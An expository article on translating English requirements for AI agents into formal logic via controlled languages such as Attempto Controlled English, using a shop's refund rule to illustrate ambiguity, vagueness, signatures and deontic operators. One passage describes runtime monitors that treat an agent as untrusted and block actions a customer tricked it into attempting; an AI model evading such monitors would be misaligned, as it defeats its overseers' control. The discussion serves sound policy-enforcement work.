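# From English Requirements to Formal Logic: Controlled Languages for Specifying AI Behaviour

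## Stages between an English requirement and a logical formula

A requirement is a statement of what a system must, may or must not do. People usually write requirements for AI systems in ordinary English, whether in a company policy, a regulation, or the instructions a language model receives before it starts work. A theorem prover, a program that works out what follows from a set of logical formulas, cannot use these requirements until someone translates them into logic. One way to do this is to first rewrite them in a controlled natural language, a restricted form of English (or another language) that people can still read and that a program can translate into logic by fixed rules.

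Take a shop whose AI assistant answers customers and can issue refunds, and suppose the shop gives it this rule:

> The assistant must not refund an order unless a manager has approved it.

Real rules look much like this one. *Writing policies in natural language*, a guide from Amazon Web Services for customers who run AI agents (language models that act by calling software tools), uses the running example of an agent that may process a refund when the amount is under $500. Its sample conditions for other rules include "only when approval status is approved-by-manager".

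### What makes a language controlled

The term "controlled natural language" is used loosely, but *A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages* (Kuhn, 2015) defines it by four conditions. The language is based on exactly one natural language. It differs from that language mainly in being stricter about words, grammar or meaning. People who speak the base language can, for the most part, understand its texts intuitively and correctly. It was also designed deliberately. These conditions exclude Esperanto, which draws on more than one language; formal logic, which untrained readers cannot follow; and specialist jargon, which nobody designed.

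A language can meet this definition without being precise. Of the 100 English-based languages in Kuhn's survey, the oldest from 1930, some are ambiguous and others are as exact as formal logic. Many are meant to help people understand one another or to make translation easier. Languages that present formal notation as readable English appeared last, and these are the ones that matter for checking rules by machine.

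Schwitter and Fuchs, in *From Specifications in Controlled Natural Language towards Executable Specifications*, proposed a controlled language for software, Attempto Controlled English (ACE), in the mid-1990s. They argued that unrestricted English led to ambiguous specifications, while many specialists in the field concerned would not understand a formal document and would hardly accept it as a contract. Controlled English was already used for technical manuals, machine translation and database queries, but very few researchers had tried it on software. Schwitter and Fuchs specified a simple cash machine in ACE, and their program translated the text into logic and ran it as a simulation. In the 2000s the Object Management Group, a software-industry consortium, issued a standard for stating business concepts and rules, Semantics of Business Vocabulary and Business Rules (SBVR). Darif, El Boussaidi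 and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Natural Language for Requirements Specification*, reviewed 133 studies from 2000 to 2024 and found that most of the approaches lacked tools, most had no validation beyond worked examples, and few had found adopters. In the 2020s language models took over much of the translation. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, describe the shift from hand-written rules and controlled languages to neural networks. The task is now called autoformalisation, the automatic translation of ordinary language into a formal language. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) credits language models with making it practical, since people no longer have to write out every detail by hand. In March 2026 AWS released a commercial service that converts English rules for agents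 into Cedar, its formal policy language, according to its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

### The refund rule in three forms

The shop's rule begins as someone's worry, perhaps that of a head of customer service who has seen too many careless refunds. That person writes the English sentence, which establishes what the shop cares about but leaves much open. For instance, "it" could mean the order or the refund, and such ambiguities come in several kinds. Each meaning that a sentence's grammar allows is called a *reading*.

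A person, or nowadays a language model, then rewrites the sentence inside the controlled language. In ACE-like English the result might be:

> If the assistant refunds an order then a manager approves the order.

The rewritten requirement replaces "unless" with "if … then" and "it" with "the order", and drops "must not". It also changes "has approved" to "approves", because the early version of ACE allowed verbs only in the active voice and the simple present. The rewriting settles which reading the author means, and a good tool makes the author confirm it. Schwitter and Fuchs's system displayed a paraphrase of its interpretation in the same controlled English, and the author either accepted the paraphrase or tried another wording. The person responsible for the rule can therefore check the chosen reading without learning logic.

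A parser, a program that analyses sentences by their grammar, takes the controlled sentence and produces a formula:

> ∀o ((Order(o) ∧ Refunds(assistant, o)) → ∃m (Manager(m) ∧ Approves(m, o)))

Read aloud, the formula is "for every order o, if the assistant refunds o, then some manager approves o." The parser follows fixed rules, so the same sentence always yields the same formula. The formula determines exactly when the requirement holds, and therefore everything that follows from the requirement.

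The formula omits two parts of the original sentence's meaning, the order of events and the obligation. Because the formula doesn't refer to time, an approval given a week after the refund makes it just as true as one given before. It also describes what happens rather than what should happen, so if the assistant issues an unapproved refund, the formula is false, whereas the shop would say the rule was broken but still in force.

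Somebody also has to choose the vocabulary before any of this can run. Brunello and colleagues illustrate the choice with three defensible formulas for the sentence "Every student passed some exam". One relates students to exams, another treats passing an exam as a single property of the student, and a third includes grades. The refund rule can also be formalised in different ways. A formula could use one property, ApprovedByManager(o), but then no later rule could require a different manager to approve a repeat refund, because managers do not appear in the formula as individuals. Alternatively, it could treat each approval as a separate entity with a date and an upper limit.

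The list of names, predicates and functions that a formula may use is its *signature*. Brunello and colleagues add a labelling and a theory. The labelling gives each symbol a meaning in English. For example, it specifies whether Approves(m, o) requires a click in the order system or whether a chat message is enough. The symbol's name can't settle this, because renaming it P7 would leave the logic unchanged. The theory supplies background assumptions. The refund rule needs one because nothing in its formula prevents the assistant from being a manager. If the assistant were a manager, it could approve its own refunds and the formula would still be true. The shop therefore needs the extra axiom ¬Manager(assistant), "the assistant is not a manager", which readers of the English rule are unlikely to think of writing down. Most work on automatic translation produces only the formula and leaves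 the labelling and theory implicit.

### The logic behind the checks

The formula is written in first-order logic, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) gives the standard definitions. A *predicate* is a symbol for a property, as in Manager(m), or a relation, as in Approves(m, o). The *quantifiers* ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there exists") make a formula general, and their order can change its meaning. "For every refunded order there is a manager who approves it" allows a different manager for each order, while "there is a manager who approves every refunded order" requires one manager to approve them all.

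A formula is true or false only under an interpretation, which specifies a collection of things, called the domain, and which of them each predicate is true of. Suppose the domain contains the assistant, a manager called Dana, and orders 17 and 18. The assistant refunds order 17, Dana approves order 17, and nothing else happens. The refund formula is true under this interpretation, which makes the interpretation a *model* of the formula. If Dana had not approved the order, the formula would be false. If the assistant had not refunded the order either, the formula would be true again, because an "if … then" formula is true whenever its "if" part is false, so an assistant that never refunds anything obeys the rule.

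Premises *entail* a conclusion if the conclusion is true in every model of the premises. For example, the refund rule and "the assistant refunds order 17" together entail "some manager approves order 17". A set of formulas is *satisfiable* if it has at least one model, that is, if all its formulas can be true together. Premises entail a conclusion exactly when the premises plus the negation of the conclusion are unsatisfiable, so a program that tests satisfiability can also test entailment.

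Suppose the shop adds another rule, "The assistant refunds every order that arrives damaged." The two rules alone are satisfiable, since managers might approve every damaged order. If we add the facts that order 18 arrived damaged and that no manager approves it, the set has no model. A satisfiability test on just the two rules would therefore miss the conflict, which would appear the first time a manager declined to approve a damaged order. Checking what the rules entail is more revealing, because together they entail that managers approve every damaged order, even though the shop never meant to regulate what managers do.

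A question is *decidable* if an algorithm can answer it in every case, in finite time. Whether last week's refunds obeyed the rule is decidable, because a program can check each order for an approval. But no algorithm can determine, for an arbitrary set of first-order formulas, whether they can all be true together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* describes how Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved this in the 1930s. A program can generate every possible proof, so if a finite set of rules contradicts itself, the program will eventually find the contradiction. If the rules are consistent, the search may run for ever without establishing that they are. This limit applies to general methods, but a modern prover would immediately determine whether a handful of refund rules are consistent.

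First-order logic as used so far describes one situation at a time. A *modal operator* lets a formula refer to other situations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic* defines □φ as true in a situation when φ is true in every situation accessible from it, and ◇φ as true when φ is true in at least one accessible situation. The situations may be ways the world could have been, or stages of a process. The kind of modality depends on which situations count as accessible, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic* lists necessity, obligation and time as members of one family.

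An obligation operator, O, can restore the missing "must". Placed in front of the refund formula, O means "it is obligatory that", and the result is true if the refund formula holds in every accessible situation, that is, every situation in which everyone respects the shop's policies. An unapproved refund this afternoon makes the plain formula false but leaves the version with O true, because refunds are still approved in all the accessible situations. In the logic of necessity, whatever is necessary is also the case, but deontic logic, the logic of obligation, has to drop the corresponding inference because people break rules. Deontic logic also has paradoxes of its own. The missing "has approved" needs a temporal operator. With "it was the case that" in front of the part about the manager, the formula is true at the moment of a refund only if the manager has already approved it.

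### What a formula adds for an AI system

A shop that has written its rules in logic can check them against one another before the assistant handles any orders. The service described in AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* uses automated reasoning to flag new policies that are too permissive or too restrictive, or that contain a condition that can never be met.

The shop can also check each action as the agent attempts it. In the AWS service, a gateway between the agent and its tools evaluates every request against the policies before letting it through. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime monitor, a program that checks actions against formal rules before or as they happen. One of its sample rules resembles the refund rule and denies a call to a protected tool when no approval is present. The rules are written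 in Datalog, a database language that treats a fact as false unless it follows from the recorded facts and the rules, so a refund does not go out if the shop loses the record of its approval.

Developers can instead train a model on principles written in English. Constitutional AI, the best-known method, uses them to shape how the model tends to respond. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) classes this method as both specification and enforcement. A trained model can apply a broad principle such as "be honest with customers" to a case that nobody foresaw, which a formula about refunds and managers cannot do. But training only makes the model tend to follow its principles. It does not establish whether the refund of order 18 complied with them, and no algorithm can determine whether two principles contradict each other while they remain in English. Palumbo and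 colleagues similarly object that safety instructions in a prompt are easy to write but do not formally guarantee that the agent will comply. Their monitor sits outside the model and treats it as untrusted, so it blocks an unapproved refund whether the model misunderstood the rule or was tricked by a customer. A shop can use such a monitor with a model trained on principles.

However, the guarantee covers the formula, while the shop cares about the English requirement. Palumbo and colleagues explicitly assume that the policy represents what the user intended, so their guarantee does not cover harmful actions that the policy permits. This is a large assumption. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, had the right meaning. Results from a single planning benchmark may not carry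 over to refund rules, but these figures are low enough that a translation should not be trusted without checking.

According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a correct translation would have to make the formal policy agree with the English source on every decision to allow or refuse, in every state the system can reach. Nobody can check this directly, because the English is ambiguous and so gives no single answer to compare with. The paper leaves open whether restricting the source text, as a controlled language does, could make the comparison reliable enough to build on.

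## Ambiguous sentences and vague terms in requirements for AI

An English requirement can fail to determine a single formula because it is ambiguous or because it is vague. An ambiguous requirement has more than one reading. A vague requirement contains a term with no sharp boundary, even if the sentence has only one reading. For example, "The assistant must not send harmful messages" is easy to parse, but people will disagree about whether a merely curt message is harmful. Writers on the subject use the two words loosely, as Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) note in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, but the two problems have different remedies. An author can remove an ambiguity by rewording the sentence, whereas a vague term stays vague until somebody defines it.

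### Kinds of ambiguity

Suppose the shop requires that "a supervisor must read every complaint". The sentence has two quantifiers, "a" and "every", and English does not mark which of them comes first in the logic:

> ∀c (Complaint(c) → ∃s (Supervisor(s) ∧ Reads(s, c)))
>
> ∃s (Supervisor(s) ∧ ∀c (Complaint(c) → Reads(s, c)))

As with the managers who approve refunds, only the formula that starts with ∃ requires one person to deal with every case. Linguists call this a quantifier scope ambiguity. Because the ∃ formula entails the ∀ formula, a shop that wants one person to deal with every case but uses the ∀ formula by mistake has a check that passes too often, while the opposite mistake produces false alarms.

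An attachment ambiguity occurs when a phrase could belong to more than one part of a sentence. In "The assistant must not email customers with unpaid invoices", the last three words may describe the customers, in which case the assistant must not email a debtor even to say that a parcel is late. They may instead describe the emails, in which case the assistant can write to anyone as long as it attaches no unpaid bills. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) uses the sentence "Every student saw a teacher with a telescope", where either the students or the teacher may have the telescope and there may be one teacher or many. These choices multiply to give four readings, and Clark and Katz report that a long sentence can have thousands of grammatical analyses, each with its own possible orders of quantifiers.

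Pronouns can make short sentences ambiguous too. In "When the assistant forwards a complaint to a supplier, it must reply within two days", "it" could refer to the assistant or the supplier. *TAPHSIR* (2022), which describes a tool for finding ambiguous pronouns, cites an estimate that they may affect up to 20% of industrial requirements.

Plurals often leave unclear whether a statement applies to each thing or to all of them together. "The assistant must not grant a customer discounts above $100" may limit each discount or their total, and a formula for the total needs a function that adds amounts. According to *How do Quantifiers Affect the Quality of Requirements?* (2020), the requirements researchers Berry and Kamsties advised against "all" with a plural noun for this reason. The paper's own experiment gives their advice only weak support, because 10% of participants answered wrongly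 about such a sentence, which was not much worse than for other quantifiers. "Some" with a plural leaves the minimum number unclear. If an assistant must "offer some alternatives" before it cancels a subscription, it may have to offer only one, or at least two.

Modal verbs can also vary in meaning. "Must" usually expresses an obligation, but "every refund must have an order number" could describe what the software makes possible. "Should" can express a duty, a piece of advice or a prediction, as in "the refund should arrive on Friday". "May not" expresses a prohibition in "the assistant may not issue refunds" but doubt in "the parcel may not arrive". *DRIP-R* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents on ambiguous retail policies, uses a clause from Amazon's return policy under which returned items "should be" unused, with tags, seals and packaging intact. The clause doesn't specify whether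 one missing tag rules out the return or only reduces the refund. *DRIP-R* attributes this ambiguity to how the clause combines its conditions, but "should" surely contributes, since "must" would have made refusal the natural reading.

"Unless" can mean "if not" or "if and only if not". For a single order, let R stand for "the assistant refunds the order" and A for "a manager has approved it":

> "if not": ¬A → ¬R
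>
> "if and only if not": ¬A ↔ ¬R

An unapproved refund makes both formulas false. They differ when a manager approves and the assistant does nothing, which is fine under "if not" and a breach under "if and only if not". Few shops want an assistant that has to refund every approved order. People more plausibly take a strong "unless" to mean that approval lifts the ban and leaves the assistant free to refund or not. Expressing that requires an obligation operator such as O, which the formulas above lack. The difference would matter if the shop also banned refunds on gift cards. If "unless" means only "if not", the gift-card ban still applies after a manager has approved, but if approval gives permission, the two rules conflict.

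Plain "if" is ambiguous in the same way. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) discusses a sentence of the form "An organization is non-profit if …", followed by three conditions. The sentence may give one way of being a non-profit, or it may define the term, so that an organisation must meet all three conditions to count.

### Readings of the refund rule

The "it" in "unless a manager has approved it" could refer to the order, the refund, or even the assistant, in which case a manager would have to certify the software first. Readers discard that last reading without noticing it, but a parser cannot rule it out from the grammar alone. The rule also leaves unclear how much an approval covers and how long it lasts. Each case below complies with the rule on one reading and breaks it on another.

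| What happens | Complies if | Breaks the rule if |
|---|---|---|
| A manager accepts a large order in March. The assistant refunds it in May without asking anyone. | "it" means the order | "it" means the refund |
| A manager approves refunding order 17. The assistant refunds one shirt that day and another a week later. | one approval covers every refund on the order | each refund needs its own approval |
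| A manager approves a refund at ten and withdraws the approval at eleven. The assistant pays at noon. | "has approved" means "approved at some earlier time" | "has approved" means that the approval still stands |

The manager may have approved the order, refunds on that order in general, or a single payment. Combined with the two options for withdrawal and the two for "unless", these three readings turn one short sentence into twelve different rules. The controlled version given earlier, "If the assistant refunds an order then a manager approves the order", commits the shop to the first reading, approval of the order. Read literally, it would allow the May refund, and a head of customer service who glanced at the paraphrase could easily miss that. ACE's fixed rules for pronouns guarantee a single reading, but they don't guarantee that it is the one the shop intended.

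Developers of tests for customer-service agents have run into the same problem. The benchmark τ-bench gives an agent a written policy and a simulated customer, then compares the agent's actions with a stored correct answer. According to *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026), loopholes in the policy affected seven of the 50 airline tasks. A later release, τ³-bench, independently revised 29 of the 50 tasks, including all seven. The probability of that overlap would be 1.6% if the two selections were unrelated. The revisions changed the customers' instructions and the stored answers, but not the policy. Two of the tasks depend on the same policy clause, and the stored answers now allow a workaround in one but not in the other.

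*PolicyBank* (2026) describes another airline clause, which gives customers with travel insurance a full refund "if" they cancel for health or weather reasons. In the stored answer, the agent also cancels insured flights for other reasons. *PolicyBank* treats this as a gap between the written policy and the intended one. Read strictly, however, "if" does not exclude other reasons, and the policy may have needed "only if" instead.

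### How often a sentence has several formulas

Clark and Katz write that human audits found more than one legitimate formalisation for up to 48% of sentences. They cite a single audit, *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, which reports that figure for one of three datasets. The datasets pair English sentences with first-order formulas, and researchers use them to train and grade translation systems. Brunello and colleagues called a sentence ambiguous if one could defend two or more formulas that use the same vocabulary but are not logically equivalent.

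| Dataset | Who wrote the English | Items audited | Ambiguous | Wrong formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MALLS | GPT-4 | 100 | 48% | 36% |
| FOLIO | people | 275 | 16.4% | 38.9% |
| Grade Grinder Corpus | textbook authors | 213 | 8.4% | 0% |

The 48% therefore comes from a hundred sentences that a language model wrote. The rate for FOLIO may overstate the share of ambiguous sentences, because 73 of its 275 items are whole stories of about six sentences each, and a story counts as ambiguous if even one of its sentences is. The items contain about 640 sentences, so the share could be as low as 7%.

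The audit's result depends heavily on how strict the reviewers are. Brunello and colleagues list recurring kinds of ambiguity, including "some" with a plural, "either … or", "if", and "the" where it may or may not imply that there is only one such thing. A reviewer who always took "some pets" to mean "at least one pet" would report fewer ambiguities. The list does not include the order of two quantifiers, although Clark and Katz use an example of that kind, "Every student read a book", to illustrate the 48%. The audit is good evidence that ambiguity is common in these datasets, but it does not give a rate for English in general, let alone for requirements.

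The work was careful but small in scale. Two reviewers with a background in mathematics or computer science each took half of every dataset, checked the other's half, and discussed any differences until they agreed. They used a language model only to suggest what each symbol meant, and verified its suggestions by hand.

They also found that many of the published formulas were wrong under any reading. In 10.5% of FOLIO items and 3% of MALLS items, the formula broke the rules of the notation, with missing brackets or misspelt symbols. In 28.3% of FOLIO items and 33% of MALLS items, the formula was well formed but had the wrong meaning. For example, MALLS pairs the sentence "A vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities" with a formula whose arrow is reversed, so it means that every relaxing vacation has scenery and activities. The same mistake in the refund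 rule would produce "if a manager approves an order, the assistant refunds it", which places no limit on unapproved refunds. Another version of the paper gives total error rates of 42.5% for FOLIO and 42% for MALLS, and Brunello and colleagues expect further checking to change the counts slightly. These errors distort research that uses the datasets, because a correct translation is marked wrong when the reference formula is wrong. With corrected references, the measured accuracy of three language models rose by 9 to 22 percentage points.

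*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) is a smaller study of actual requirements. A language model formalised each of 64 requirements for a dialysis machine five times, and a solver tested whether the versions were equivalent. Twelve requirements (18.8%) received formulas with different meanings. Two of the requirements set alarm thresholds for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", so both apply at exactly 200. After a round of clarification, no requirement produced conflicting formulas. That is encouraging, but the method detects an ambiguity only when the model's formulas differ in meaning, so it misses any requirement that the model misreads the same way all five times.

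### What a choice of vocabulary rules out

The audit held the vocabulary fixed, but the choice of vocabulary also limits what later sentences can add. In their survey of autoformalisation, Brunello and colleagues define a correct formula relative to the signature, labelling and theory introduced earlier. Given the meanings in the labelling and the assumptions in the theory, the formula must be true exactly when the sentence is. Written out, their three formulas for "Every student passed some exam" are:

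> φ₁: ∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Exam(y) ∧ Passed(x, y)))
>
> φ₂: ∀x (Student(x) → PassedSomeExam(x))
>
> φ₃: ∀x (Student(x) → ∃y ∃g (Exam(y) ∧ Grade(x, y, g) ∧ Sufficient(g)))

Each formula's vocabulary limits what can be added later. The vocabulary of φ₂ has no exams, so it cannot express that two students passed the same exam. The vocabulary of φ₁ has exams but no grades, so it cannot express a later sentence about students with top marks. The vocabulary of φ₃ has grades but no predicate for passing, so it cannot directly describe a student who passed an ungraded exam.

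A background theory can connect vocabularies. Someone who wanted both Passed and Grade could put them in one signature and add this axiom:

> ∀x ∀y (Passed(x, y) ↔ ∃g (Grade(x, y, g) ∧ Sufficient(g)))

With the axiom, φ₁ and φ₃ are equivalent. Without it, a prover cannot get from a good grade to a pass.

The refund formula given earlier has the same limitation as φ₂. It uses Refunds(assistant, o) and Approves(m, o), so it contains orders and managers but no individual refunds or approvals. The labelling can repair one problem, by specifying that Approves(m, o) means "m has approved refunding o" rather than "m has accepted o as a sale". It cannot distinguish the first shirt from the second. For that, refunds and approvals have to become things in the domain:

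> ∀r (RefundByAssistant(r) → ∃m ∃a (Manager(m) ∧ Gives(m, a) ∧ Covers(a, r)))

Here r is a single refund and a is a single approval. The shop can now add that no approval covers two refunds:

> ∀a ∀r ∀s ((Covers(a, r) ∧ Covers(a, s)) → r = s)

No formula in the old vocabulary expresses this. The richer vocabulary also requires more detailed records, because the order system must now record which refunds each approval covers, whereas the old vocabulary required only a tick beside the order.

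The reviewers of MALLS found extreme cases of this problem in predicates such as WorksInNewsIndustryAndReportsOnEvents, which pack a whole clause into one name. They split these predicates into parts. They left other unusual choices alone because, without more context, they saw no principled reason to prefer a finer or a coarser vocabulary. The survey found no work that explicitly evaluates the quality of a signature, so a team cannot look up which one is best.

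### Vague terms and agreed definitions

Suppose the shop also requires that "the assistant must not share sensitive customer data". A parser has no difficulty with this:

> ∀d ((CustomerData(d) ∧ Sensitive(d)) → ¬Shares(assistant, d))

The difficulty is entirely in the word "sensitive". A card number obviously counts and a shirt size probably doesn't, but a delivery address is unclear. *DRIP-R* gives a refund example, a clause that accepts returns in "original or unused condition" without defining the phrase. If a customer wore a jacket at home for ten minutes, the customer and the shop could reasonably disagree about whether it qualifies. Further parsing won't settle the disagreement, because both sides already parse the clause the same way.

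*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that enforcement can carry guarantees when the policy is written in a language with precise semantics and usually refers to a well-defined set of actions, such as the calls a phone app can make to the operating system. Agents have no such set because they combine tools as they go and visit arbitrary web addresses. The policies people want for agents also use words like "sensitive" and "harmful", which apply differently in different contexts. The paper concludes that formal policy languages cannot express how to interpret these words.

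Taken literally, the conclusion is too strong. A formal language can contain the predicate Sensitive, and a prover can reason with it, for instance to derive that the assistant may not share addresses if addresses are sensitive. What logic cannot supply is the list of things that are sensitive. The paper comes close to this point itself when it observes that an English policy and a formal one can be compared only relative to an agreed stock of predicates and their interpretations, including what qualifies as sensitive. That suggests a reply. The shop does not need a definition of sensitivity for all purposes, only one for its own records:

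> ∀d (Sensitive(d) ↔ (CardNumber(d) ∨ Password(d) ∨ HomeAddress(d) ∨ HealthDetail(d)))

For a shop with a few kinds of record and a fixed set of tools, this reply seems right. The definition will sometimes produce the wrong result. It stops the assistant from giving a courier the address, and it allows the assistant to share a purchase history that reveals a customer's religion. But the shop can foresee these consequences and amend the list. How a monitor decides whether a given piece of text is a health detail is a separate problem.

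"Harmful" is harder to define, and the best evidence on how much definitions can help comes from content moderation. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) replaced paragraph-length definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime with long documents that rule on borderline cases. The harassment document has more than 300 lines and covers, for example, whether abuse aimed at an AI counts. Six language models then labelled real conversations with ChatGPT under both kinds of definition. With the short definitions, pairs of models disagreed on between 2 and 66 conversations per 1,000, depending on the model and category. With the long ones, the more capable models disagreed on fewer than 3 per 1,000, and in the best case disagreement fell 57-fold.

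People did less well with the same documents. On a set of test prompts for harmful behaviour, three human annotators disagreed on 301 items per 1,000 for non-violent crime, while three language models disagreed on 84. For hate speech, the figures were 23 and 13.5 per 1,000. Berlin and Swanda found that annotators reacted to alarming surface features or filed items under a neighbouring category instead of applying the written rules. They argued that a specification this detailed is more than a person can hold in mind.

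So people can agree on a definition of a harmful category for one domain, but for a broad category the definition may become too long to apply. It is also still in English, and a model has to interpret it case by case, which makes it less exact than the four-part definition of "sensitive". Some vague terms need much less definition than others. Published one-paragraph definitions of hate speech already led to nearly the same labels, while those of non-violent crime, which ranges from copyright infringement to drug manufacture, led to very different ones.

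*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) recommends a similar method for the broad principles on which developers train models. It would supplement each principle with human decisions on a varied set of cases, much as courts do with statutes. The paper grants that telling a model to be fair has worked surprisingly well, but argues that this gives little basis for predicting what the model will do in a new context.

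Some authors want to keep a rule vague so that it can adapt to unforeseen circumstances or so that people with different aims can all accept it. Dong and colleagues tested the second idea on two large public discussions and found no sign that more ambiguous statements attracted broader support.

### Disagreement over published model specifications

AI developers publish long documents in English about how their models should behave, and several teams have measured how far readers, mostly language models, agree on what the documents require. Disagreements among the models matter because developers use language models to judge compliance during training.

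Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave three models the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec and asked them whether 5,000 responses complied with it. Pairs of models agreed between 68% and 77% of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of the responses as problematic, and the other two flagged about 36%. Models flagging responses at random at those rates would agree about half the time. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.42.

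In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. OpenAI's o3 judged the response compliant because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out well-established theories violated the requirement of factual accuracy. Both evaluated the response against the same text, and Zhang and colleagues confirmed that most of the disagreements they examined came from differences of interpretation rather than oversight. But the rate of disagreement is probably lower in ordinary use, since the team generated its scenarios to force a choice between two values.

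In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had five open models judge whether responses in ordinary conversations complied with 56 rules. The rules were adapted from the constitution of Anthropic's Claude, the list of principles used in its training. For 20 of the rules, the models failed to reach a unanimous verdict in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, the share exceeded 85%. One of these two required a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

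Part of this disagreement may come from the adaptation. The original principles were for choosing which of two responses is better in some respect, and He and colleagues turned them into absolute requirements. It is easy to say which of two replies shows more concern for humanity, but much harder to say whether a reply about a spreadsheet shows a desire solely for humanity's benefit. The disagreement is still a useful warning for anyone who wants formulas, because the kind used so far needs the absolute version.

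Readers can also agree on each principle but disagree about how to combine them. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) keeps the principles fixed and compares ways to reach a verdict from them, such as a majority vote, a vote in which one principle takes priority, and a language model's overall judgement. The paper treats disagreement between these methods as a measure of what the written constitution leaves unspecified. Dong and colleagues cite a finding by Clifford and colleagues (2026) that different ways of executing one constitution agree only 73% of the time.

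A single agreement rate does not distinguish readers who are each sure of a different answer from readers who are all unsure. Dong and colleagues propose a score that does. They ask each reader whether a rule permits a case and, separately, whether it prohibits the case. They combine the two answers into a number x, which is 1 for "permits", 0 for "prohibits" and ½ for a reader who answers no to both. If x̄ is the average over all readers, the disagreement on that case is 4x̄(1 − x̄).

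Suppose ten readers judge whether the noon refund was allowed after a manager withdrew approval at eleven. If five are certain that it was and five are certain that it was not, x̄ is ½ and the score is 1, the maximum. If all ten are undecided, the score is also 1. But the score splits exactly into a part due to differences between readers and a part due to doubt within each reader. The first group's score comes entirely from differences between readers, and the second group's entirely from doubt. An ambiguity that nobody has noticed would tend to produce confident readers who disagree, while a borderline case of a vague term would more often produce doubt. In a test on university speech policies, scores from simulated readers correlated well with scores from real people, but the test covered only that domain. Scores can be compared only between rules judged on the same cases by the same readers.

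He and colleagues also tried to reduce disagreement without changing the rules, by giving all the judges the same strategy for interpreting them. They took twelve strategies from legal practice, such as keeping narrowly to the text or reading it broadly in light of its purpose. On the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, judges given no strategy were the least consistent, or nearly so. The effect depended on the rule, as many strategies improved agreement on "minimize assumptions about the user", but only a few did so on the rule about humanity's benefit.

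## Attempto Controlled English and its translation into first-order logic

He and colleagues gave their judges a shared strategy for interpreting rules, but each judge still had to decide how to apply it. With Attempto Controlled English (ACE), a parser applies the strategy. The parser uses only a sentence's words and grammar, so it assigns the same meaning every time. The Attempto project at the University of Zurich developed ACE. *Attempto Controlled English for Knowledge Representation* (Fuchs, Kaljurand and Kuhn, 2008) describes it as a first-order logic language with the syntax of a subset of English. People can read an ACE sentence as ordinary English, but they may then find meanings that the parser never assigns.

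### Vocabulary and grammar

Function words such as "if", "every", "not" and "must" determine the logical structure of an ACE sentence, and users cannot change them. The content words are nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. In 2008 the parser's common lexicon had nearly 100,000 entries, and users could import another for their own field. Multi-word expressions need hyphens, as in "credit-card" or "look-up".

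The parser has no definitions of content words. Fuchs and colleagues give the example of "unacceptable", which has no connection to "acceptable" until somebody writes "Everything that is not acceptable is unacceptable." A shop would similarly have to add "If an assistant reimburses an order then the assistant refunds the order", or a rule about refunding would not cover an assistant that reimbursed an order. The people who write the rules can also use ACE to state the background assumption ¬Manager(assistant), which the refund rule needs, as "No assistant is a manager."

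Construction rules determine which sentences belong to ACE. In Attempto's *ACE 6.7 Syntax Report*, a noun phrase generally consists of a specifier and a noun. The specifier can be a determiner such as "a" or "every", a number phrase such as "at least 3", or a possessive such as "the clerk's". Proper names, pronouns and variables can stand alone, but "manager" and "order" need specifiers, so "Manager approves order" is not ACE. A simple sentence has a subject, a verb and any objects the verb needs, and may also include adverbs and prepositional phrases. Writers build longer sentences with words such as "and", "or", "that" and "if … then".

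The shop's original rule, "The assistant must not refund an order unless a manager has approved it", breaks the construction rules in three places. The grammar allows "must" and "does not have to", but not "must not". It has no "unless". It also has no perfect tense, which rules out "has approved". The nearest simple conditional is:

> If an assistant refunds an order then a manager approves the order.

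The version used so far began with "the assistant". ACE treats a phrase with "the" as a reference to something already mentioned in the text. If there is no such thing, it treats "the" as "a", so the earlier version, on its own, translates into the same formula as this one, and both apply to every assistant. A shop that wants to regulate one particular program can give it a proper name.

### How ACE fixes a single reading

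Many sentences that satisfy the construction rules would still be ambiguous in English. Attempto's *ACE 6.7 Interpretation Rules* determine which reading each one has, and a writer who wants another reading has to rephrase the sentence.

| Sentence | Its only reading in ACE | How to express another reading |
|---|---|---|
| A supervisor reads every complaint. | One supervisor reads them all. | For every complaint a supervisor reads it. |
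| An assistant emails a customer with an invoice. | The assistant uses or attaches an invoice. | An assistant emails a customer who has an invoice. |
| A customer returns a jacket that is clean and has a receipt. | The customer has the receipt. | A customer returns a jacket that is clean and that has a receipt. |
| Two managers approve a refund. | The managers approve one refund together. | Each of two managers approves a refund. |
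| It is false that a customer pays and a parcel arrives. | No customer pays, but a parcel arrives. | It is false that a customer pays and that a parcel arrives. |

The order of the quantifiers in the sentence determines their order in the formula. A prepositional phrase modifies the verb, never the noun before it. Repeating "that" extends a relative clause or a negation over the second half of a sentence. Plurals refer to a group acting together unless the writer adds "each of". With "each of", the two managers in the table may approve different refunds. With these devices, ACE can express eight readings of "2 girls lift 2 tables", each in its own sentence.

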